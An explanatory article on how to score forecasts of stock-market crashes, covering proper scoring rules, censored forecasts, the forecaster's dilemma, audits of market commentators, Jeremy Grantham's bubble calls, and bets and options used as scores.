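The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes into account how far the forecast was from the actual date. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe it as the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. For crash dates, the scorer takes the probability the forecaster gave to a crash by the end of each year, compares it with 1 if the crash had happened by then or 0 if it had not, squares the difference, and adds up the results. Lower scores are better.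 The forecaster who picked year one gets 2.57, and the one who picked year three gets 0.91.

Statisticians disagree about whether a forecast should get credit for placing probability close to the actual outcome. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability given to what happened, or to a small interval around it, should affect the score. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite. For crashes, there is a good practical case for giving credit for near misses, because an investor who sells one year too early usually misses less of the boom than one who sells three years too early.

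Some forecasters give only a single date. To score it, the scorer has to know what the date stands for. If it is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks a crash is as likely as not to have happened, the scorer can fairly average the number of years by which the forecaster's dates miss. If it is the mean, that score can favor the wrong forecaster, so the scorer should square the misses before averaging them. Either score can be calculated only after the crash happens.

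### Forecasts that are still open

At any moment, many crash forecasts are unresolved. Statisticians call such cases right-censored, because they know only that the event hadn't happened by the time they stopped looking. Medical studies have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end.

Leaving out the open forecasts and scoring only the rest favors people who always predict early dates. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) demonstrated this in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* with 10,000 simulated products that eventually fail. Two forecasters had the same information about each product, but one correctly expected a final random delay to average one month, while the other expected half a month. After four months, about 21 percent of the products had failed. On those products alone, the forecaster who wrongly expected the shorter delay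 had the better CRPS, 0.24 against 0.32.

The bias arises because products that fail early tend to be the ones whose last delay was short. Similarly, an early crash makes the bearish forecaster who predicted the earliest date look best, while the markets in which that forecaster was wrong are still rising and aren't scored. Newspapers tend to make a similar error by judging forecasters only after a crash.

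The remedy is to score what the forecaster said about the time that has passed. If no crash has happened by year three, her log score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to three years without a crash. The hazard table shows this score after three years, with the forecaster who said 5 percent ahead at −0.15. Her lead is provisional, and she loses it when the crash comes, but it is correct on the evidence of those three years. Taggart and colleagues applied this kind of log score to all 10,000 products with a six-month cutoff, and the better forecaster had the lower penalty, 0.55 against 0.71.

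Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, turn this into a general principle that scorers should censor the forecast in the same way as the data, then apply an ordinary proper score. A scorer who stops looking after three years should merge the forecast probabilities for all later years into one outcome, "not yet". The principle works for the log score, the Brier score and the CRPS.

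Some plausible scoring shortcuts fail. The survival-CRPS, published in 2020, scores the whole forecast if the event has happened but only part of it if the event is still open. In Taggart and colleagues' simulation with a two-month cutoff, it again ranked the pessimistic forecaster first.

Scoring is also harder when follow-up ends at different times for different forecasts. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, proved that extensions of four standard scores are proper under certain conditions. Some of these scores need weights that depend on the true distribution of event times, which nobody knows. When Jonkers and colleagues took the weights from each forecast instead, the log score ranked the true forecast second in three of four simulated settings. Their own scores, which take the weights from the pattern of censoring, ranked it first every time. A scorer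 can avoid most of these adjustments by evaluating all forecasts on the same calendar date, set in advance.

All these methods assume that follow-up doesn't end for a reason connected with the crash. That assumption can easily fail in crash forecasting, because a long boom drives bears out of business. Julian Robertson closed Tiger twenty days after the Nasdaq peaked, and a scorer who stopped following him a year earlier would have missed the fall. Forecasters can also quietly stop repeating a warning once it becomes embarrassing. If scoring stops then too, the remaining crash-free years don't count against them. The simplest protection is to agree at the start that the last published forecast counts until the deadline.

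A score can use only the years observed so far, so two forecasters who agree about the next three years but disagree about the following seven will have identical scores in year three. For the same reason, average crash dates can't be scored early. Suppose both forecasters say there is an 80 percent chance of a crash in year one. If it doesn't come then, one expects it in year 10 and the other in year 20. Their average dates are 2.8 and 4.8 years, but nothing that happens in the first five years can show which is better. Taggart and colleagues prove that no score can fairly reward an average date under a fixed cutoff. A median date can be scored fairly because it doesn't depend on how late the late cases are. This is also true for a crash that may never come, which has no average date.

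Forecasters who give one probability for a distant deadline create a smaller version of the same problem. A 40 percent chance of a crash within five years doesn't specify how the risk is spread across those years. If the scorer assumes a constant hazard, it is 9.7 percent a year, and the log score after two years without a crash is −0.20. But a forecaster who expected all the danger in year five should have scored zero at that point, which is the best possible score. Scorers can avoid having to guess by asking for yearly hazards at the start.

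### What one number leaves out

If forecasters are asked only whether prices will fall by at least 40 percent, a crash of 41 percent and a crash of 78 percent count the same. Suppose two forecasters both gave a 20 percent chance of a 40 percent fall, but one gave a 10 percent chance of a 60 percent fall and the other only 1 percent. They would get the same score on the question about a 40 percent fall. After a fall like the Nasdaq's between 2000 and 2002, an added question about a 60 percent fall would give them Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.98. Asking about several sizes at once is a crude version of the CRPS. Lerch and colleagues explain that a scorer can give large events extra weight and keep the score proper. The weights have to be part of the rule for every forecast, whether or not a large event follows.

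Henriksson and Merton's measure has a similar weakness. It assumes that a forecaster's chance of being right doesn't depend on how far the market moves, so someone who predicts every small dip but misses the one collapse would score well despite losing a lot of money.

Scores also leave out what mistakes cost people who rely on the forecasts. Suppose a crash costs an unprotected investor $30,000, and a year of protection prevents the whole loss. The investor should buy protection whenever the chance of a crash that year is higher than the price of protection divided by $30,000. This table gives the total cost of following each of the four forecasters for twenty years.

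| Yearly price of protection | Permanent bear | Base-rate forecaster | Selective forecaster | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| $6,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| $15,000 | $300,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The permanent bear is a much better guide than the optimist when protection is cheap, even though the bear's Brier score is seven times as high. If protection costs $15,000, the selective forecaster's warnings are worthless to this investor, because a 40 percent chance of a crash doesn't justify buying it.

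Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by the statistician Mark Schervish that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event amounts to a weighted average of the losses from decisions by investors with different break-even probabilities. The Brier score gives these investors equal weight. The log score weights an investor who acts at 1 percent about 25 times as heavily as one who acts at 50 percent, so it suits people for whom missing an unlikely disaster would be ruinous.

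*Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues that economists should judge forecasts by the decisions people use them to make, as meteorologists already did. An investor who knows her break-even probability could score forecasters only on the decisions she would have made. But any score built on a single break-even point treats all the probabilities on one side of it alike. The hit rate has this weakness too, because it is the score for an investor who acts at exactly 50 percent. If forecasters publish their probabilities, each user can work out a table like this one with her own costs.

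## Telling skill from luck and from hindsight

A proper scoring rule favors the better forecaster on average, but a career contains so few crashes that luck can easily put the worse one ahead. Suppose the true chance of a crash is 20 percent every year. One forecaster says so, and a rival says 5 percent. The rival's Brier score minus the better forecaster's is

0.95² − 0.80² = 0.2625 in a year with a crash

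0.05² − 0.20² = −0.0375 in a year without one

The yearly gap averages 0.20 × 0.2625 − 0.80 × 0.0375 = 0.0225 in the better forecaster's favor. It takes only two values, 0.30 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.30 × √(0.20 × 0.80) = 0.12, more than five times the average.

Over N independent years, the average gap has a standard error of 0.12/√N. To pass a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, it has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. The expected gap is that large when

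√N = 1.645 × 0.12/0.0225 = 8.77

which makes N about 77 years. Even then, the better forecaster has only an even chance of passing, because the actual gap is as likely to be below its expected value as above it. For an 80 percent chance, the expected gap has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher:

√N = (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.12/0.0225 = 13.26

Telling the two forecasters apart takes about 176 years, and until then the wrong one is often ahead. Their scores tie if crashes come in one year out of eight, so the wrong forecaster leads after twenty years if there have been two crashes or fewer. The chance of that is 21 percent. After ten years, the wrong forecaster has a 38 percent chance of leading.

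Showing that the rival's 5 percent forecast is wrong takes less time than comparing the two forecasters' scores. If the chance of a crash were 5 percent, the probability of four or more crashes in 27 years would be only 4 percent, compared with 82 percent if the chance of a crash were 20 percent. Comparing the scores takes longer because the rival's forecast could be wrong and still be closer to the truth than the other forecaster's.

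The number of years needed also depends on how far apart the forecasts are. If the difference is a third as large, the test takes nine times as long.

| Rival says (the truth is 20%) | Average yearly gap | Years for an even chance | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.0025 | 693 | 1,583 |
| 10% | 0.0100 | 173 | 396 |
| 5% | 0.0225 | 77 | 176 |
| 40% | 0.0400 | 43 | 99 |
| 80% | 0.3600 | 5 | 11 |

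The last row is only approximate because the method works badly for so few years, but a decade is usually enough to identify a permanent bear. Finding out whether 15 or 20 percent was the better forecast would take longer than a human lifetime.

### More forecasts of the same crashes

A forecaster who publishes a one-year forecast every month makes 240 forecasts in twenty years. But each forecast shares eleven of its twelve months with the next, so a single crash can determine the outcome of twelve of them.

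Lerch and colleagues describe how the standard test for comparing two forecasters, the Diebold-Mariano test, deals with this. The test divides the average score gap by its standard error. For one-year forecasts made monthly, the variance behind that standard error has to include the covariances between gaps up to eleven months apart:

variance = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ₁₁)

γ₀ is the variance of a single gap, and γⱼ is the covariance between gaps j months apart. If the correlation shrinks in line with the overlap, from 11/12 to 1/12, the total is 12γ₀, and the 240 monthly forecasts carry about as much information as 20 yearly ones. A scorer who ignored the overlap would make the standard error about 3.5 times too small and would declare one of two equally good forecasters better in 32 percent of tests instead of 5 percent.

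Forecasting several markets helps more, but only if they don't all crash together. If the score gaps in m markets have a correlation of ρ with each other, the m markets are worth

m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This table applies the formula to twenty markets and the 176 years needed for an 80 percent chance.

| Correlation between markets | Twenty markets are worth | Calendar years needed |
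|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 26 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 92 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between markets, even a thousand markets would provide no more evidence than two independent ones. Real crashes do cluster in time. The 21 industry crashes, for example, fell into about eight groups by date. A scorer can lower the correlation by asking whether each industry will fall much further than the overall market.

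### The forecaster's dilemma

Most people wait for a crash and then look for someone who predicted it, rather than comparing scores over decades. If people examine forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. They list headlines such as "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so" about economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. Forecasters who gave no alarm can be prosecuted. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. The country's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

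To show how this misleads, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a random part with twice the variance. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part, and a second forecaster always predicted the long-run average of zero. An "extremist" also knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
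|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best in the extreme cases. Outcomes in the highest 5 percent average about 2.1, mostly because of luck that nobody could have foreseen. The perfect forecasts for those cases average only 0.7, while the extremist's average 3.2, which is slightly closer to the outcomes. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes much more predictable, the perfect forecaster did best in the extreme cases too. The dilemma is therefore worst for events that are hard to predict, such as the date of a crash.

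The same mistake can make ordinary forecasters look unusually bad. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, in *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, cite Nir Kaissar's analysis of Wall Street strategists, who overestimated the S&P 500's level at the end of 2008 by 64.3 percent. Kaissar complained that their forecasts "were least useful when they mattered most". But the index fell from 1,468 to 903 that year, so a forecast of no change would have been 63 percent too high, which is about the same error as the strategists made.

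### Giving crashes more weight

A scorer may still want crashes to count for more, since they matter more. The obvious method is to multiply the score in crash years by some number, but this makes a proper score improper. Suppose a scorer multiplies the Brier score by 10 in crash years. A forecaster who believes the chance of a crash is q but states p then expects a score of

10q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

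which is lowest at

p = 10q/(10q + 1 − q)

If she believes the chance of a crash is 20 percent, she should say 71 percent. If crash-free years have zero weight, she should always say 100 percent. Lerch and colleagues cite a general proof by Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan that, when the weight depends on the outcome, the best strategy is to multiply one's honest probability of each outcome by that outcome's weight and rescale the results to add up to one.

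Threshold-weighted scores avoid the problem by attaching the weights to questions instead of outcomes. Each year the scorer asks for the probability that the market will fall by at least 20, 40 and 60 percent, computes a Brier score for each answer, and adds the scores using weights fixed in advance, such as 1, 2 and 4. Forecasters get the best expected score on each question, and therefore the best expected total, by reporting the probabilities they believe. A calm year counts as much as a crash year because the scorer asks the same three questions in both.

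Suppose a careful forecaster gives these falls the correct probabilities of 30, 10 and 3 percent, and an alarmist gives them 70, 50 and 30 percent.

| | Year with no large fall | Year with a 50% fall | Average over all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful forecaster | 0.11 | 2.11 | 0.51 |
| Alarmist | 1.35 | 0.95 | 1.28 |

The alarmist still wins in the year of the crash but loses overall. When Lerch and colleagues applied a continuous version of this score to their simulation, the perfect forecaster again ranked first and the extremist ranked last.

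Weighting does not make up for a shortage of crashes. Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores distinguished a correct forecast from one that exaggerated the risk of extreme outcomes. In the far tail, the ordinary log score was much more reliable than the weighted scores. A scorer should therefore use weights to decide which errors matter, not to detect skill sooner.

Threshold weights work only with probability forecasts, but many commentators give a single number, such as "stocks will fall 30 percent". *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) shows how to score these forecasts on large outcomes. Under squared error, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the average outcome she expects. Taggart splits squared error into parts that each keep this property, one of which covers only large outcomes. Let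 x be the forecast fall, y the actual fall, and a the size at which a fall counts as large, which is 20 percent in the examples.

| Case | Score (lower is better) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and fall both below a | 0 | Forecast 10, fall 0: score 0 |
| Forecast and fall both at least a | (x − y)² | Forecast 50, fall 40: score 100 |
| Large fall, small forecast | (y − a)² | Forecast 10, fall 50: score 900 |
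| Small fall, large forecast | (x − y)² − (a − y)² | Forecast 50, fall 0: score 2,100 |

The false alarm in the last row is what scorers miss if they look only at years with large falls.

Choosing which years to score by what people forecast can also go wrong. In Taggart's example, a weather agency compares two rainfall systems only in hours when at least one of them forecasts 20 millimeters or more. The second system's operators see the first forecast before issuing their own, so they can forecast exactly 20 whenever they expect that to score better than the first forecast. If only the first system's forecasts decide which hours count, its operators can keep every hour out of the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9. Grouping a single forecaster's record by her forecasts is still safe, for example to check whether crashes followed about 40 percent of her 40 percent forecasts.

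### Why a famous hit can be a bad sign

After a crash, the people who predicted it may be worse forecasters than those who didn't. Suppose 80 of 100 commentators are careful. They warn before 10 percent of crashes and in 2 percent of calm years. The other 20 are excitable, and warn before 60 percent of crashes and in 50 percent of calm years. After a crash, 8 careful and 12 excitable commentators can say they predicted it.

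If crashes happen in 10 percent of years, the chance of a crash after the next warning is 13 percent if it comes from one of these 20 successful commentators, compared with 16 percent if it comes from a commentator picked at random from all 100. Listening only to people who called the last crash therefore makes the warnings less informative, because it favors those who warn readily.

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, derived this effect from a formal model and found results consistent with it in two laboratory experiments and in economists' published forecasts. According to RealClearMarkets' *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), the forecasts ran from July 2002 to July 2005, and an outcome counted as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records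 overall. The one with the most correct extreme forecasts "had, by far, the worst forecasting record".

In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang says that people who overreact to what they see are more likely to make extreme predictions. People who weigh all the evidence rarely make such predictions because extreme outcomes are rare.

The evidence from economists is fairly thin. A reviewer at Daily Speculations objected that it covers only three years, already old at publication, and uses an unfamiliar measure of accuracy. An outcome 20 percent away from the average prediction is also a surprise but not necessarily a crash. The model's logic doesn't depend on those three years, but it does require enough excitable forecasters for them to outnumber the careful ones among those who succeed. A correct crash call by someone with few false alarms is still good evidence of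 skill.

### Audits of market commentators

To avoid selecting forecasters by their successes, an auditor has to collect their failures too. The largest public attempt is *Guru Grades* (2026), by the research firm CXO Advisory. From 2005 to 2012, the firm collected 6,582 public forecasts of the US stock market by 68 commentators, the oldest made in 1998, and graded 46.9 percent of them as right.

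CXO compared each forecast with the S&P 500's return over the period the forecast seemed to cover. A bullish call had to beat the normal return, which CXO put at 0.6 percent for a month and 8 percent for a year. If a forecast was bullish about the next six months and the market rose only 1 percent, CXO counted it as wrong. This keeps forecasters who are always bullish from getting credit for the market's usual rise.

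The commentators were not necessarily worse than coin flips, because the market may beat its average return in more or less than half of all periods. CXO also graded some complex forecasts as both right and wrong, which pulls the average toward 50 percent. Other weaknesses, most of which CXO points out, are that it had to interpret vague statements, gave every forecast equal weight, and compared people active in different years.

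Individual grades are much less reliable than the average. The top commentator, David Nassar, was right 68 percent of the time, but Kiplinger's *Which Market Gurus Get It Right the Most?* points out that all 44 of his graded forecasts came from one 18-month period. Ken Fisher's record of 66 percent on 120 forecasts looks stronger. If those forecasts were independent, someone with a true hit rate of 47 percent would almost never score that high by luck. But if overlap reduced every commentator's record to about 30 independent forecasts, at least one of the 68 commentators would probably reach 66 percent by luck.

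Bailey and colleagues reanalyzed CXO's data because they thought long-range and specific forecasts should count for more. They gave each forecast a weight from 0.25 to 1 for its horizon and halved it if the forecast was vague. A program assigned the weights by searching for keywords such as "soon". They tuned the program on 14 commentators whose forecasts they had also rated by hand, and its accuracy figures for those commentators differed from the hand-rated figures by 8 percent on average.

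The new weights lowered most commentators' scores, and Bailey and colleagues concluded that the majority did no better than chance. The weights depend on what people said, not on what happened, so they don't create a forecaster's dilemma. But they effectively shrink an already small sample, because the 14 percent of forecasts with the longest horizons carry about a third of the total horizon weight. John Buckingham rose from eleventh place to first, with a score of 79 percent, on only 17 forecasts. The study also relied on CXO's judgments of which forecasts were right, so it can't correct any mistakes in those judgments.

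CXO now grades predictions made since 2022 and includes the benchmark that its first collection lacked. By December 2, 2026, commentators had been right on 42 percent of 1,222 predictions. Someone who always said stocks would rise, on the same dates and under the same rules, would have been right 62 percent of the time.

Commentators' scores differ mostly because some were bullish and others bearish in a rising market. On stance alone, bullish calls were right 62 percent of the time and bearish calls 23 percent. The 21 commentators with enough predictions for a grade were bullish in about 47 percent of their calls. A group with that mix of views and no sense of timing would have been right about 41 percent of the time, which matches the 41 percent these commentators achieved.

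Eight commentators have grades in both collections, and their old and new hit rates have a correlation of 0.64. This seems to reflect a lasting outlook rather than lasting skill, though eight people are too few to prove anything. If we subtract from each new hit rate the score that the person's mix of bullish and bearish calls would predict, the remainder has about zero correlation with the old hit rates. Ed Yardeni, who has the best new grade, does beat the score predicted from his mix of calls, with 71 percent against 53. But even if all the calls were independent, there would be about a 14 percent chance that at least one of 21 commentators would do that well by luck.

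### Jeremy Grantham's bubble calls

Jeremy Grantham, who co-founded the investment firm GMO in 1977, has one of the longest public records of calling bubbles. By his own account in *Waiting for the Last Dance* (Grantham, 2021), GMO sold all its Japanese stocks in 1987, when they cost more than 40 times earnings. They rose to 65 times earnings, and GMO did badly for three years. It stayed out of the Japanese market for three years after the peak and made money overall. In late 1997, GMO sold US stocks at 21 times earnings, and they rose to 35 times. GMO lost half of its asset allocation business before the market crashed, but the crash more than made up for its investment losses.

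These are some of his more specific forecasts since then. The details up to 2009 come from CXO Advisory's list of his calls.

| Date | Forecast | What the S&P 500 did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2004 | A low below 700 in two or three years | Stayed above 1,350 in that period; fell below 700 in March 2009 |
| March 2005 | No market bottom until 2009 or 2010 | Reached its low of 677 in March 2009 |
| October 2007 | "A modest up year" | Fell 44% in about a year |
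| January 2009 | Buy slowly and carefully | Rose 32% in about a year |
| January 2021 | An "epic bubble", likely to end by early summer at the latest | Rose 29% by January 2022, then fell 25% by October |
| January 2023 | 3-to-1 odds of reaching about 3,200 by the end of 2024 | Never closed below 3,800 |

Grantham's March 2005 forecast is less impressive alongside his others. It appeared to date the bottom four years in advance, but four months earlier he had given a different date, and two weeks after the market's peak in October 2007 he predicted a modest rise. He wrote that predicting the quarter in which a market peaks is "all but impossible", and that his good calls in 2008 and 2009 were more luck than he could hope for in a 50-year career.

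CXO graded 44 percent of his calls between 2000 and 2012 as right, but warned that it had very few to judge. The grades also depend heavily on interpretation. He made three bearish calls between November 15, 2004 and January 2, 2005, and the market returned 4.0, 4.4 and 5.9 percent over roughly the year after each. CXO graded them wrong, right and wrong, respectively. All three would have been right if a bearish call only required the market to return less than its normal 8 percent, and all three would have been wrong if it required the market to fall.

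Since 2022, CXO has counted 52 of his calls, none of them bullish, and graded 19 percent as right. That is close to the 23 percent that bearish calls score on stance alone, so his low grade reflects a bearish outlook in a rising market more than especially bad timing.

The January 2023 forecast in *After a Timeout, Back to the Meat Grinder* (Grantham, 2023) is the easiest to score because it has a probability, a price and a deadline. It gave 3 to 1 odds, or 75 percent, that the S&P 500 would fall from 4,017 to 3,200 by the deadline. The index did not fall that far, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.56, where lower is better. A random model with no trend and 20 percent volatility gives such a fall a 41 percent chance, for a score of 0.17. This is a bad score, but for only one forecast, and well-calibrated 75 percent forecasts are still wrong a quarter of the time.

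Grantham prefers a different standard. In January 2021, he wrote that a bubble call succeeds if there comes a time when an investor is "pleased to have been out of the market". This standard is very lenient because it has no deadline. If stocks outgrow cash by m a year on average, measured in logarithms, and have a volatility of σ, the chance that they will at some later time be at least a fraction d worse off than cash since the warning is

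(1 − d)^(2m/σ²)

If m is 4 percent and σ is 20 percent, the exponent is 2, and a warning issued on a random day has a 64 percent chance of eventually saving an investor at least 20 percent compared with staying in stocks. Grantham could claim three such successes in a row, for Japan, the technology boom and 2008. The chance of getting three in a row by luck alone would be 26 percent.

A forecast without a deadline can still be proven wrong. In July 2013, the economist Terry Burnham predicted that the Dow would fall to 5,000 before it passed 20,000. Bailey and colleagues report that the Dow passed 20,000 in January 2017 without having dropped below 14,700, so his forecast was wrong.

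Grantham's warning about the boom of 2020 and 2021 has not met even his lenient standard. He expected that selling in midsummer 2020 would eventually pay, and he had already warned investors that June, according to Bloomberg's *Grantham Renews 'Epic Bubble' Warning After Stocks' Record Year*. The S&P 500 ended that month at 3,100. At its low in October 2022 it was 3,577, about 15 percent higher, and on December 4, 2026 it was 7,297. Ignoring dividends and interest, the index would have to fall 58 percent from that level before someone who sold at the end of June 2020 could buy back at the same price.

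He has a partial defense, because the most speculative stocks did collapse. QuantumScape, a battery company with no sales, fell 96 percent from its December 2020 peak. He also argues that 2022 was a separate bubble whose collapse was cut short. He told Fortune (2026) that ChatGPT's release that November started a new frenzy in a market that was still overpriced.

This may be a good explanation of what happened, but it should not change the score. In 2023, Grantham wrote that he had expected the market's fall in 2022 even without the surprises of war and inflation. A scorer who gives full credit for a correct warning despite bad surprises should also count a wrong warning as a miss when there were good surprises.

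His recent warnings are bolder but harder to score. He told Fortune there was a "slim to none" chance that the AI bubble would not eventually burst, and in June 2026 he warned that US stocks could fall 70 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *'Don't Own US Stocks'* (2026). He gave no deadline for the bubble to burst and no probability for the 70 percent fall.

### When a warning can be wrong most of the time

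Grantham's best argument is that bubble calls shouldn't be judged on precise timing. If people are allowed to call a bubble only when they can say when it will peak, nobody will try, and investors will "ride over the cliff every cycle". A missed crash can cost far more than a false alarm, so warnings can be useful even if most of them are wrong.

Following warnings has a break-even point, as the price of protection did in the scoring example. If acting on a false alarm costs C and acting on a correct warning saves L, following the warnings pays when more than a fraction C/(C + L) of them come true.

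If selling on a warning costs an investor 8 percent in missed gains when there is no crash, and saves 40 percent when there is, the investor breaks even if 8/48, or about 17 percent, of the warnings are right, which means five out of six can be wrong.

The warning also has to change what the investor does. With a base rate of 10 percent, this investor should normally stay in the market. The selective forecaster's warnings, which come true 40 percent of the time, are therefore worth following, and the permanent bear's are not. If missed crashes were so expensive that the break-even rate was 5 percent, the investor should always stay out and would need neither forecaster.

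How early a warning can come depends on how fast the price rises and how far it later falls. Someone who sells k years before the peak and buys back at the bottom comes out ahead if

k < −ln(1 − D)/ln((1 + g)/(1 + r))

where g is the yearly rise until the peak, r is the interest rate on cash, and D is the size of the fall. If stocks rise 20 percent a year, cash earns 5 percent, and prices then halve, selling up to about five years early still pays. With a 25 percent fall, the limit is about two years.

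This is why Grantham's early exits could work in Japan and in 1997 but not in 2020. The S&P 500 rose 55 percent between the end of June 2020 and its peak in January 2022. An investor who sold at the end of June 2020 needed the index to fall 35 percent from that peak to break even, but it fell 25 percent.

The formula also assumes that the investor buys back at the bottom, which is about as hard as selling at the top. Grantham told investors to start buying in January 2009, and without that advice his earlier warnings would have been worth much less. A forecaster who never withdraws a warning leaves investors to decide for themselves when to sell and when to buy back.

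## Using bets, options and short positions as scores

People who predict a crash are often challenged to bet on it. A bet fixes some weaknesses of a public warning, because it has a price, a size and usually a settlement date. Under ideal conditions, the profit is equivalent to a proper score. But the profit from real trades also depends on loans, fees and the path the price takes as it falls, so it is a much less reliable score.

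### How a bet pays the log score

Suppose a prediction market sells "yes" shares, which pay $1 if there is a crash this year, for 6 cents, and "no" shares for 94 cents. A forecaster with $100 thinks the chance of a crash is 20 percent. If she divides her money in proportion to her beliefs, she spends $20 on "yes" and $80 on "no", and ends the year with

$20/0.06 = $333 after a crash

$80/0.94 = $85 after a quiet year

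One "yes" and one "no" together always pay $1, so she can get the same result by spending $14.89 on "yes" shares and keeping the rest in cash. Gamblers call this the Kelly bet, after the physicist John Kelly, who worked it out in 1956. If her beliefs are right, this stake makes her money grow fastest in the long run.

With a belief of b and a market price of m, a crash multiplies her wealth by b/m and a quiet year multiplies it by (1 − b)/(1 − m). In logarithms, the change is

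ln b − ln m after a crash

ln(1 − b) − ln(1 − m) after a quiet year

In both cases this equals her log score minus the market's. The table shows what happens to $100 when bettors with different beliefs face the same price of 6 cents.

| Belief | After one quiet year | After one crash year | After three quiet years and a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $104 | $33 | $38 |
| 6% | $100 | $100 | $100 |
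| 20% | $85 | $333 | $205 |
| 80% | $21 | $1,333 | $13 |

The bettor who puts the yearly chance of a crash at 20 percent loses 15 percent of her wealth in each quiet year, and a crash multiplies what is left by 3.3. If she starts with $100, she has $108 after seven quiet years and a crash, but only $92 if the crash comes after eight. In the long run she makes money if crashes come in more than about 12 percent of years. The bettor who puts the chance at 80 percent also predicted the crash, but he has lost 99 percent of his money by the time it comes.

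The second row shows that profits measure only how much a forecaster improves on the market, so even a knowledgeable forecaster earns nothing if she agrees with an accurate market price.

### What a stake reveals

Accepting a bet shows only whether someone thinks the event is more or less likely than the odds imply. Remmelt Ellen staked $5,000 on an AI crash against Marcus Abramovitch's $25,000. Those odds would have looked favorable to anyone who put the chance of a crash above one in six, whether they believed it was 17 percent or 90 percent.

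We can learn more from the size of the stake, but only if we know the bettor's wealth. At Ellen's original estimate of 25 percent, the Kelly stake is 10 percent of wealth, so $5,000 would suit someone with $50,000. At Abramovitch's estimate of 4 percent, it is 76 percent of wealth, so $25,000 would suit someone with about $33,000. A richer person with the same estimate who stakes $25,000 is betting less than the Kelly amount. This is normal, since few people want to risk three-quarters of their savings on one bet.

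People also bet for reasons other than belief. An engineer at an AI company would lose income in an AI crash, so she may sensibly bet on one to offset the loss, even at a price she thinks is slightly too high. A forecaster who refuses to bet may not believe her own forecast, or she may dislike risk or doubt that the other side will pay.

The revenue levels in Ellen's bet were far too low to test either belief. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus set them at $1.6 billion a year for OpenAI, $400 million a year for Anthropic, and $8.5 billion a quarter for Nvidia's data center business. Nvidia's data center business took in $89 billion in one quarter of 2026, more than ten times the level in the bet.

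### When the forecast is right and the trade loses

Most people who bet on a crash do it in the stock market, by selling short or buying puts. A put is the right to sell something at a fixed price, the strike, until a given date. The buyer can lose only what the put cost, but the put loses value every day that the price stays the same.

Suppose a chip index stands at 100 and has a volatility of 35 percent. Ignoring interest, the standard option formula values a one-year put with a strike of 80 at $4.92. If the index is still at 100, the put is worth $2.21 after six months and $0.75 after nine. The table compares three ways to bet on or predict a crash this year.

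| What the index does | Forecast of a 40% drawdown within the year | Put held for the year | Short sale held for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 60 in month 11 and stays there | Right | +$15 | +$40 |
| Falls to 60 in month 3, then recovers to 100 | Right | −$5 | $0 |
| Rises to 160, then falls to 90 | Right | −$5 | +$10, if the seller survives the rise |
| Drifts down to 85 | Wrong | −$5 | +$15 |
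| Stays at 100, then falls to 60 in month 13 | Wrong | −$5 | $0 |

The forecast and the put give the same result in the first row and the last two, but the put loses money in two of the three years in which the forecast is right. In the second row, a buyer who sold the put in month three would have received at least $20. The profit therefore also depends on when the buyer sells, which isn't part of the forecast.

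A trader who borrows can be forced to sell before anyone knows whether the forecast was right. In July 2026, the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had bet heavily on AI, faced margin calls (lenders' demands for more security). It sold a large part of its stocks to the investment firm Citadel, according to Fortune's *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (2026). Armani (2026), in *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*, puts the fund's holdings at about four times its own capital and its loss at 67 percent. With that much borrowing, a fall of about 17 percent in its holdings would cause that loss. The main chip index reached a record in early October, so a July forecast that chip stocks would be higher by then was right, but the fund had already had to sell.

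Fortune reported that the trading firm Jane Street, which had invested in the fund, lost about $15 billion that month, partly on other bets in Asia. But the firm had earned more than $40 billion in trading revenue since the start of the year, so it could afford the loss. Two investors with the same opinion can get very different results because one has more money in reserve.

The cost of holding a position can also change suddenly. On some crypto exchanges, traders bet on share prices with perpetual futures, contracts with no end date in which one side regularly pays the other to keep the position open. Armani reports that traders betting that the Korean memory maker SK Hynix would rise were paying 297 percent a year on July 13, and that two days later those betting against it were paying 63 percent. For the Chinese memory maker CXMT, the rate for short sellers went above 400 percent a year,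 or more than 1 percent a day. CXMT's price had fallen 20 percent in two weeks, but then rose 30 percent in five days. Someone who shorted it before the fall and held on was down 4 percent, not counting these payments.

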